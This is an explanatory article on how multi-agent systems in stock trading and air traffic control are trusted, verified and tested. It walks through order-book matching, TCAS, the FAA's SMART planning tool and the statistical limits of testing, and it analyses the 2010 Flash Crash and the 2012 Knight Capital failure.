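# Trust and Assurance of Multi-Agent Systems in Stock Trading and Air Traffic Control

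## What are multi-agent systems, and what do they do in stock trading and air traffic control today?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. An agent is a program or a person that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A stock market is a multi-agent system because trading programs and human traders buy and sell the same shares, and every trade changes the prices the others respond to. Air traffic control is another, in which controllers, pilots, airline staff and several kinds of software move aircraft through the same airspace and have to keep them from colliding. No single designer built all the agents in either system.

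Computer scientists have worked with the idea since the 1980s. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent, at its most general, as a computational entity that makes its own decisions. This definition covers only software, but it should also include people, because a controller's instruction or a trader's order changes the situation for every program nearby, just as another program's action would.

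With ordinary software, engineers care about what a program does and when it does it. Once software makes its own decisions, engineers often also need to know why it chose one action over another, according to *Verifying Autonomous Systems* by Fisher, Dennis and Webster. The paper calls an agent "rational" if it has explicit reasons for its choices and can explain them if necessary. A neural network can also act on its own and so counts as an agent, but its reasons are often opaque, which the paper says makes such systems very hard to develop, control and analyse.

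### Trust, and the evidence for it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent when its failure would harm them. A pilot trusts collision avoidance equipment when they climb as soon as it signals them to, without having seen the other aircraft. An agent's trustworthiness is the degree to which it will behave as the people relying on it expect. Equipment that directed a pilot into the path of another aircraft would be untrustworthy in that situation, even if the pilot readily obeyed. People can also distrust a trustworthy agent, as when a nervous trader switches off an algorithm that would have worked as expected.

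Assurance is the work of gathering evidence that justifies confidence in a system's behaviour. For example, a trading firm might replay a past week of market data to a new algorithm and examine the orders it produces. To judge those orders, the firm needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. It might limit the algorithm to holding 50,000 shares in any one company. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, so the firm would look for any sequence of events that could push the algorithm over that limit. Validation checks whether the specification matches what its users need. The limit might fail validation because two copies of the algorithm could each stay within it and together leave the firm with 100,000 shares, more than it wanted.

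Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check every case in a model, whereas a test checks only a sample. An aviation engineer might write equations for how two aircraft can move, state the minimum distance between them as a formula, and prove that, from every starting position in the model, a certain turn keeps them at least that far apart. Dennis and colleagues define formal verification as assessing whether a specification in formal logic holds for a formal description of the system. People write both the specification and the description, and either can be wrong.

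### How an order book matches trades

Most stock exchanges use an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. A trader who sends a limit order names a number of shares and the worst price they will accept. If someone on the other side has already offered that price or a better one, the exchange's matching program makes the trade at once. Otherwise the order waits in the book until a match arrives or the trader cancels it.

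On most exchanges the best price goes first, and among orders at the same price the earliest goes first. Take a book with these orders in it:

| Order | Side | Shares | Price | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | 300 | £10.00 | 09:00:02 |
| B | Sell | 200 | £10.02 | 09:00:01 |
| C | Sell | 100 | £10.02 | 09:00:04 |
| D | Sell | 500 | £10.05 | 09:00:03 |

A new buyer now asks for 400 shares at up to £10.05. The buyer gets 200 shares from B and then 100 from C, both at £10.02, and the last 100 from D at £10.05. D's order arrived before C's but is filled after it because price takes priority over arrival time. The buyer pays £4,011 in total. The lowest selling price has risen from £10.02 to £10.05, and D still has 400 shares on offer.

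That move makes the market a multi-agent system, because every other participant can see it and may act on it. A program that follows trends may buy because the price is rising. A market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the gap between the two prices, may cancel its orders and post new ones at higher prices. Those actions change the book again, within thousandths of a second if programs take them. The matching program has no goal of its own and applies the same rules whether or not a price makes sense, so exchanges add separate rules for pausing trade.

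### How people and equipment keep aircraft apart

Air traffic control aims to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. In American airspace between airports, controllers commonly keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The work is divided into layers that differ mainly in their time horizon.

Traffic managers plan the furthest ahead. Hours or days in advance, they compare the flights that airlines have scheduled with what airports and airspace can handle, and they delay or reroute flights when demand exceeds capacity. Their planning tools help them avoid giving a controller more aircraft than one person can manage. The managers do not keep particular pairs of aircraft apart themselves.

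Each air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace and gives pilots headings, heights and speeds. Controllers work minutes ahead because two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. When a controller notices a conflict, sometimes with the help of software that predicts where two tracks will meet, he or she moves one of the aircraft. The pilots read the instruction back, carry it out and keep watch themselves. They may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

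The last layer is the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, which has a successor family named ACAS X. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, receives their altitudes in reply, and estimates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest. It first alerts the pilots to a converging aircraft. If the two keep converging, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, less than a minute before the aircraft would meet. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots are to follow this instruction even if a controller has just told them the opposite. TCAS needs no input from the ground, so it still works when a controller has made a mistake or the radar has failed.

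### Where the two sectors differ

Rival firms build the agents in a stock market. They keep their trading strategies secret because a strategy loses much of its value once competitors know it, so a firm cannot test a new algorithm against its competitors' programs. It has to guess how those programs behave from their orders in old market data, which cannot show how they would have reacted to the new algorithm.

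Aviation agents mostly cooperate under common rules. Airlines file flight plans, controllers and pilots use standard phrases, and makers of collision avoidance equipment build to a shared standard so that one company's unit can coordinate with another's. An engineer assessing such a unit can assume a good deal about how the other aircraft will behave. Those assumptions fail if the other aircraft lacks the equipment or its pilot does not comply.

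The contrast is one of degree, since traders accept the exchange's rules and airlines compete for runways at popular hours. Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, complained to a Senate hearing that his agency relies on airlines to "simply schedule however they want" (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). Traffic managers spend much of their day sorting out the result.

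A second difference is that an exchange can halt trading when something goes wrong. The halt may cost investors money, but it gives people time to work out what happened. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a safeguard in aviation has to leave somebody able to fly them and keep them safely apart.

### Why researchers keep returning to these two sectors

Dennis and colleagues name two situations in which people need systems that decide for themselves. The first is when a place is too remote or dangerous for direct human control, as with deep-sea exploration, space probes and the cleaning of contaminated sites. The second is when events are too complex or too fast for a person to handle, as with automated stock trading, robot swarms and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. Fisher and colleagues give a similar list and add work that is too long or repetitive for people to do well. Both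 groups note that autonomy can also be cheaper, since human operators need training, supervision and safe conditions.

These examples are illustrations from the opening pages of technical papers, and neither paper measures how fast a person could trade or avoid a collision. The aviation example is also limited to unmanned aircraft, which have nobody on board to act on a warning, whereas the equipment on an airliner still relies on the pilots to act. The point about speed still holds for trading in thousandths of a second and for the final seconds before a collision.

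Speed is only one reason the two sectors are useful to researchers. Both already state some of their rules as numbers, such as the minimum separation between aircraft or a limit on a trader's position, which makes those rules easy to turn into specifications. Both also keep detailed records that investigators can use to reconstruct a failure. And because trading is largely competitive and air traffic control is largely cooperative, a method that works in air traffic control may fail in trading.

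### What the two sectors use now

The agents that act fastest are old technology. Trading algorithms have placed orders by fixed rules for decades, and airliners have carried the collision avoidance system TCAS for about as long. Newer AI tools are mostly used for work where a person has time to read a suggestion and reject it.

The FAA's new planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), fits that description. The agency began limited use of it on 21 September 2026. The launch covers the airspace around Washington, including its three main airports, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software to airlines, built SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The tool combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths,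 traffic flow and controller staffing. It compares expected traffic with available capacity and shows where bottlenecks may form, hours, days or even weeks ahead, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

SMART then recommends changes to schedules and routes, mostly before aircraft leave the ground, and updates its recommendations as conditions change. In MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the FAA says that its staff review every recommendation and that managers at local control facilities can accept or decline it. The tool runs alongside the FAA's existing systems and does not separate aircraft. According to FedScoop, it is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, and the FAA does not present it as a safety improvement.

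The public argument has partly been about whether that description is right. Don Beyer, a congressman whose Virginia district includes one of the airports, objected to "an unproven AI air traffic control system". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool serves traffic managers and that "the machine never makes a decision". Buckendorf's account of what SMART does is more accurate, because controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft separated. Beyer's word "unproven" is harder to dismiss, because the benefits that officials described at the launch were forecasts. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, expected travellers to notice a gradual improvement by the following summer. The controllers' union told reporters that it had no role in designing or testing the tool.

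Advice about schedules could also affect safety indirectly. If managers accepted a plan based on a poor forecast, more aircraft might enter a controller's airspace than the controller had expected. The controller would still be responsible for keeping them apart but would have less time for each.

The best recent evidence on finance comes from a survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of conduct in British financial firms. They published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, among them banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full survey with its detailed questions on AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.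 Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code. At most 9% of respondents used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

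Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The firms also reported on themselves. The 9% doesn't show that people still place most trades by hand, because algorithms that split large orders into small pieces by fixed rules are also agents, and their use is routine. The figure is so low that firms probably left these algorithms out when asked about AI agents, although some respondents, such as insurers, may also have little trading to automate.

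Later news reports are consistent with this. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting from 13 November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Hong Kong may be moving a little faster. Its securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local licensed companies in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% of respondents had adopted AI agents and another 25% were running pilots, and the uses included some trading-related work. The article does not break down how much freedom those agents had, so it does not show that any of them chose trades.

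British officials are nonetheless considering risks beyond present use. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's warning that such systems could amplify price swings and make it harder for firms to find cash or willing buyers when they need them. The concern is about the agents as a group, so it would remain even if each firm were satisfied with its own.

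### Reliance, and the grounds for it

One problem is whether people will rely on these agents. SMART can shorten delays only if traffic managers accept at least some of its suggestions. A bank gains little from an agent if employees redo all of its work. Designers can influence how much people rely on a tool by training them, changing how it displays its advice, or letting them overrule it.

A persuasive display does not give people good grounds for relying on these systems. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms in the British survey relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important of those outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. A contract settles who pays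 after a failure, but it is weak evidence about how likely a failure is.

Both sectors now rely on human review as a safeguard, and it depends on both problems. A traffic manager who approves a recommendation adds protection only if they could have recognised a bad one, which takes time, information and some idea of how the tool fails. The Financial Policy Committee anticipated agents that start actions without such review. According to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, the committee said one of the central challenges would be making increasingly autonomous models behave as reliably as intended. A firm might hope to meet that challenge for a single agent by testing it thoroughly before use, but in a market or busy airspace the agent's behaviour also depends on what all the other agents do.

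## Why can testing not show that a group of agents will behave as expected?

A test checks only a sample of cases, so engineers need a further argument to extend a good result to the cases they did not try. This is easy for a bridge, because one that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Software is less regular, since changing one input can send a program down a different branch. The behaviour of a group of agents also depends on the order in which they act. Testing each agent alone does not show how the group will behave, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test.

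### The number of possible behaviours

Take the trading firm whose two copies of an algorithm could together hold twice as many shares as it wanted. Suppose the firm gives both copies, A and B, a shared limit of 50,000 shares. Each copy now reads the firm's total holding and then buys 10,000 shares if there is room. The firm already holds 40,000, so only one copy should buy. The four steps can happen in six orders:

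| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Final holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | A buys | B reads | B holds off | 50,000 |
| A reads | B reads | A buys | B buys | 60,000 |
| A reads | B reads | B buys | A buys | 60,000 |
| B reads | A reads | A buys | B buys | 60,000 |
| B reads | A reads | B buys | A buys | 60,000 |
| B reads | B buys | A reads | A holds off | 50,000 |

Four of the six orders break the limit. A tester could still run the program for weeks without seeing a breach, because a breach occurs only when the two copies act within microseconds of each other. Testing either copy alone would never reveal the problem.

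Computer scientists call each such ordering an interleaving. Two agents with 10 steps each have 20! / (10! × 10!) interleavings, or 184,756, which is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first agent. Three agents with 10 steps each have 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!), about 5.55 trillion, and four have about 4.7 × 10²¹. A computer that ran a million tests a second would finish the two-agent case in about a fifth of a second, the three-agent case in 64 days, and the four-agent case in about 149 million years.

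Many of these orderings have the same outcome. If two programs trade different shares, it may not matter which acts first. But when they trade the same share, nearly every order one program sends changes the order book that the other reads.

The arithmetic so far applies to agents that follow a fixed list of steps, but many agents choose their steps as they go. A common design for these agents is belief-desire-intention (BDI). The agent's beliefs are its data about the world, its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a goal, a condition for using the plan, and a list of steps. A step can be a simple action or a smaller goal with plans of its own.

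*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that wants to get home. It can take a train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or catch a bus at any time. If it walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, that plan fails and the agent looks for one it has not tried. If it is raining, the agent chooses the bus. If the bus drivers are on strike and the rain has stopped by then, it can still cycle.

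Such agents can behave in an enormous number of ways. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) cites counts of more than 10¹⁰⁰ for a uniform tree of goals three layers deep and more than 10¹¹ for an industrial workflow. In a uniform tree, every goal has the same number of plans and every plan has the same number of smaller goals.

The later paper by Winikoff and Cranefield derives the formulas behind such counts. Take a small tree with two plans for each goal and two smaller goals in each plan above the bottom layer. In the bottom layer, an agent that never retries can achieve a goal in two ways, one for each plan. One layer up, a plan needs both of its smaller goals, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and the choice between two plans doubles that to 8. An agent that does retry has four ways to succeed even in the bottom layer, because either plan may work at once or may work after the other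 has failed. The gap widens quickly:

| Layers of goals | Ways to succeed without retrying | Ways to succeed with retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The three-layer program contains only 62 actions. An ordinary program of 62 statements, with no loops, has at most about 7 billion paths, and a typical one has far fewer. All these figures are for one agent. If two such agents ran side by side and nothing failed, each would carry out 13 actions, and the pair would already have about 170 billion possible behaviours.

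Retrying also makes the agents more reliable. In a larger tree, with three plans for each goal and a 5% chance that any action fails, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that the agent misses its main goal 72% of the time without retrying and 0.81% of the time with it. Removing retrying to simplify the tests would therefore make the agent less reliable.

Real programs are less regular than these trees. The industrial workflow, from the carmaker Daimler, had 57 goals. Even on the simplest assumption about its plans, it had about 966 billion ways to succeed. Its developers reported that one of their big challenges was keeping the model consistent across all their test scenarios. Winikoff also quotes a report on a steelmaking agent system that did very well in every test, but the engineers would have had to test every steel recipe with every arrangement of cooling boxes before releasing it for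 production.

Engineers rarely test every path through ordinary software either. A weaker standard requires only that the tests take every branch of the program at least once. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, found that this would take between 141 and 10,777 tests for the uniform trees in the earlier paper, which is quite feasible. But engineers generally regard the standard as a minimum, because tests that meet it can still miss faults. In the first row of the table for the shared-limit example, one copy buys and the other holds off, so a single run takes both branches of the program and misses the fault.

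The path counts for BDI agents do not apply directly to every agent in the two sectors. TCAS and simple trading algorithms follow fixed rules and probably have far fewer paths of their own. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) lists the software that sequenced landings at Sydney airport among early applications of agents. Its planning task was closer to those that BDI agents are designed for. The actions of both kinds of agent still interleave with those of all the other agents around them.

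### Why tests of the parts do not add up

Engineers usually test a large system in parts. Winikoff argues in his 2010 paper that this works poorly when an agent pursues one goal after another, because pursuing the first goal may leave the agent in a situation that the tests of the second did not include.

Suppose a tool advises controllers on steering an aircraft around a storm and then back to its route. Its makers test the detour, and the aircraft always clears the storm. They test the return from positions up to 10 miles off the route, and the aircraft always returns safely. In use, the detour around a wide storm takes an aircraft 25 miles off its route, and the turn back takes it across another stream of traffic. Both sets of tests were sound, but neither covered a return from that far away.

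Proofs can avoid the gap. Suppose the engineers prove two statements about a model of the tool:

1. From any permitted start, the first stage ends with the aircraft within 15 miles of its route and clear of other traffic.
2. From any position within 15 miles of the route and clear of other traffic, the second stage returns the aircraft safely.

Together these two statements prove that the whole manoeuvre is safe from any permitted start, because the first guarantees everything the second assumes. If each stage has 1,000 possible paths, engineers can analyse the stages separately and cover 2,000 paths, whereas testing the whole manoeuvre just as thoroughly might take 1,000 × 1,000 runs, or a million.

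Proofs about different agents are harder to combine. While one aircraft turns back, another agent may move into its path, so each proof needs an assumption about what the other agents will do. Aviation's shared standards supply some of these assumptions. A trading firm has no such standard for its rivals' programs, so it can combine proofs about its own programs but not about the market as a whole.

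Some faults appear only when agents act as a group. Researchers use the term emergent behaviour for what the whole system does that no single agent was designed to produce. Winikoff and Cranefield mention programs that solve problems by imitating an ant colony, where testing one ant reveals little about the colony. Similarly, a hundred trading programs might each sell when a share falls by 2%. Each may pass its tests, because its owner wants it to sell then. But if they all hold the same share, the first sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the rest. The 2010 Flash Crash showed how fast American share prices can fall once sales trigger more sales.

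### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some safety requirements allow less than one failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would take impractically long to show that a system meets such a target.

Assume that failures strike at random and at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is then

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the engineers need a test so long that a system with that rate or a worse one would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 with λ = 10⁻⁹ gives

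T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

Without a failure, the test would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand units running in parallel would still need 340 years. If one failure occurred, the required time would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then corrected the program, they would have to start again, because the correction might have introduced a new fault.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates of life-critical software in practice. They also found that extrapolating from how the gaps between failures lengthen as engineers remove faults would still require excessive testing.

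Engineers can also have separate teams write separate versions of the program, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail at once only once in 10 billion uses. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If just one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincided with a failure of the second, both would fail once in 100 million uses, a hundred times as often. Showing that the failures were independent at that level would again take an impractical amount of testing. In air traffic control, a controller, a pilot and a TCAS unit likewise protect an aircraft better together than any one of them could alone, but multiplying their failure rates assumes that a single event, such as a faulty altitude report, will not cause all three to fail.

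*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), distinguishes building a dependable system from demonstrating that it is dependable. A program might well fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two explained that they wrote the earlier paper in response to actual requirements for some safety-critical systems, which limited failure rates to below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

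According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the same standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Engineers can sometimes calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Designers can make an aircraft's control computers meet these conditions, but nobody can do this for a stock market.

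Trading firms seldom need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, but the same formula gives impractically long test times even for much less strict targets. To be 95% confident that an algorithm fails on fewer than one trading day in 1,000, a firm would need about 3,000 trading days without a failure, or 12 years. In that time its competitors would replace their programs many times, so the assumption of a constant failure rate would not hold. Testing on many shares at once helps less than it seems to, because in a crisis most shares fall together.

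### Why old market data cannot show an agent's own effect

Backtesting a trading algorithm means running it on recorded market data. It takes few resources and exposes programs that crash, misread prices or send far too many orders. Its main weakness is that the recorded data cannot change in response to the algorithm's trades.

In the previous section's order book, sellers offered 300 shares at £10.02 and 500 at £10.05, and a buyer paid £4,011 for 400 shares. Suppose an algorithm makes the same purchase in a backtest, using a recording of the market without that buyer, and then buys another 400 shares a second later. The recording still shows 300 shares at £10.02, so the backtest charges £4,011 again. In a real market, the first purchase would have used up the cheaper shares, and the next 400 would cost £10.05 each, or £4,020 in total.

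Even £4,020 is right only if no market maker or trend-following program reacted to the first purchase. Some firms add an estimate of how far their orders will move the price, but they have to base it on past trades, which may have been smaller or made in calmer conditions.

The error may be negligible for a small order in a heavily traded share, but it grows with the size of the order and is worst when few others are willing to trade. A firm can run a new algorithm in the live market with small sums to see real reactions, but only to small orders.

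Firms are also tempted to backtest many algorithms on the same data and keep the best. If a firm tests 100 worthless algorithms, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about five will. The firm can set some data aside for a final check, but the check becomes less reliable each time the firm uses that data to test another algorithm.

### What simulation adds

In a simulated market, the new algorithm trades against artificial traders, such as market makers and trend followers. Its orders move prices, and the artificial traders respond. The firm can also create conditions absent from its records, such as every market maker suddenly leaving.

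The artificial traders follow rules that the programmers had to guess. The programmers can adjust these rules until the simulated prices rise, fall and cluster much as real ones do, but quite different groups of traders may produce similar prices. If the algorithm causes a crash in the simulation, the firm has found a danger worth investigating, but a run without a crash shows only that the algorithm behaves well among the traders the programmers imagined.

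Simulation is stronger evidence in aviation because engineers know more about the other agents. Physics limits how fast an airliner can turn or climb, radar records show how aircraft approach one another, and pilots train to respond to a TCAS instruction in a standard way. Engineers can use this knowledge to simulate many encounters and measure how often a collision avoidance system fails.

This approach also shortens the impossible test of 3 billion hours, because the simulation can skip the uneventful flying. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft has a dangerous encounter once in 100,000 hours. The system must then fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 to keep collisions below 10⁻⁹ per hour. About 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, and a computer could run them quickly.

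The result depends on the assumed encounter rate and on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones. If real pilots respond more slowly than the simulated pilots, or a new kind of drone flies in ways missing from the radar records, the true risk may be much higher. Engineers can check those assumptions against flight records and update them. A trading firm has far less evidence for checking its assumptions, and its competitors may change their behaviour as soon as the new algorithm starts to trade.

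### What testing can still find

Testing is still a good way to find faults. A test can run the actual program on the actual machine, whereas a proof usually concerns a model that may leave something out. When Winikoff tested a simulated cleaning robot, he found faults that his proof had missed. He also describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues planted faults at random in a specification. Random testing found most of them easily, and it found some that a model checker, a program meant to explore every reachable state, had missed.

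Testers can also do better than the enormous counts suggest, because many faults show up in small cases. For example, a tester who forced the two trading programs with a shared limit through all six orderings of their steps would find the fault without having to try three agents with ten steps each. Winikoff cites experiments in which small cases exposed many of the errors in a range of models. Small cases are less likely to expose faults that arise only among many agents, such as a wave of selling among a hundred programs.

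Winikoff and Cranefield add that nobody can test a person in every situation either. Examiners certify pilots and surgeons on a sample of their work, and passengers and patients accept the result. Airlines supplement the examination by putting a second pilot in the cockpit. Winikoff and Cranefield recommend similar precautions for any agent whose mistakes could have dire consequences.

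## What do past accidents in the two sectors show?

Exchanges record every order and airliners carry flight recorders, so investigators can often reconstruct a failure second by second. Their reports show which faults got past each sector's tests and human checks. In several of the worst cases, the programs worked as designed, and the harm came from how programs and people interacted.

A useful question about each accident is whether any agent departed from its specification, which for people means the rules and procedures they work under. If one did, better verification or training might have prevented the accident. If none did, either a specification was wrong or several reasonable specifications did not fit together.

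### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell by more points within one day than ever before. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares respectively.

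The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because they make money on the contracts if the market falls. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to insure shares it held.

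The company used an algorithm to sell the contracts, with a target of 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, because a busy market can absorb more. But that reasoning holds only if heavy trading means many people want to buy and keep the contracts.

That assumption failed because many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, although the contracts had not reached anyone who wanted to keep them.

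Suppose long-term investors buy 5,000 contracts in a minute and nobody else trades. The algorithm sells 450 in the next minute. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves and raise the volume to 40,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 3,600 in the following minute, even though the long-term investors want to buy no more than before. These numbers are invented, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

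By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Remaining offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

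The fall had already spread to individual shares as some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Falling share prices then triggered small investors' standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. Market makers had kept offers at such prices in the book to meet their duty to quote at all times, never expecting anyone to accept them.

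The day after the official account appeared, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the fund's part in this. The fund's contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume in the E-mini, and it sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, it accounted for less than 5% of sales.

These figures are compatible with the official ones. If the fund sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards. Its low share during the steepest fall may result from the algorithm's design, since a target based on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume is surging. According to these figures, other sellers did most of the selling during that fall, but they might have acted differently without the fund's earlier orders, because fast traders were reselling contracts that the fund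 had supplied. CME Group was also defending its own market.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records that identify the account behind each trade, and concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up price changes slightly, but on 6 May it helped to empty the order book, even though the high-frequency traders were behaving much as they had on the three previous days.

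The official account drew partly on an early version of this paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The researchers could not directly measure how much the fast traders cost the market makers, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London, with spoofing. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that others would expect the price to fall, and the authorities alleged that these orders contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much his orders contributed. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had written in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems the best reading.

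Nothing in the official account suggests that the selling algorithm malfunctioned. It followed a rule that did not take price into account, though its owner presumably cared about price. In the terms used earlier, the algorithm would have passed verification but failed validation. Sarao's software, by contrast, did what he wanted, although he broke the law.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the official account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

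The program, SMARS, split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the count to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

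Before that change, Power Peg would have sent ten child orders of 100 shares for a parent order of 1,000 and then stopped. Without the counter, it would keep sending child orders until somebody intervened. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent order was complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

The fault was harmless as long as nothing switched Power Peg on. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate only the new function. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages and missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

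When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, because it had sold shares it did not have.

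Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flag now activated it there too. The rollback failed because the previous version contained the defect and customers' orders still carried the flag, although rolling back is often a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update.

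The firm had received warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped them.

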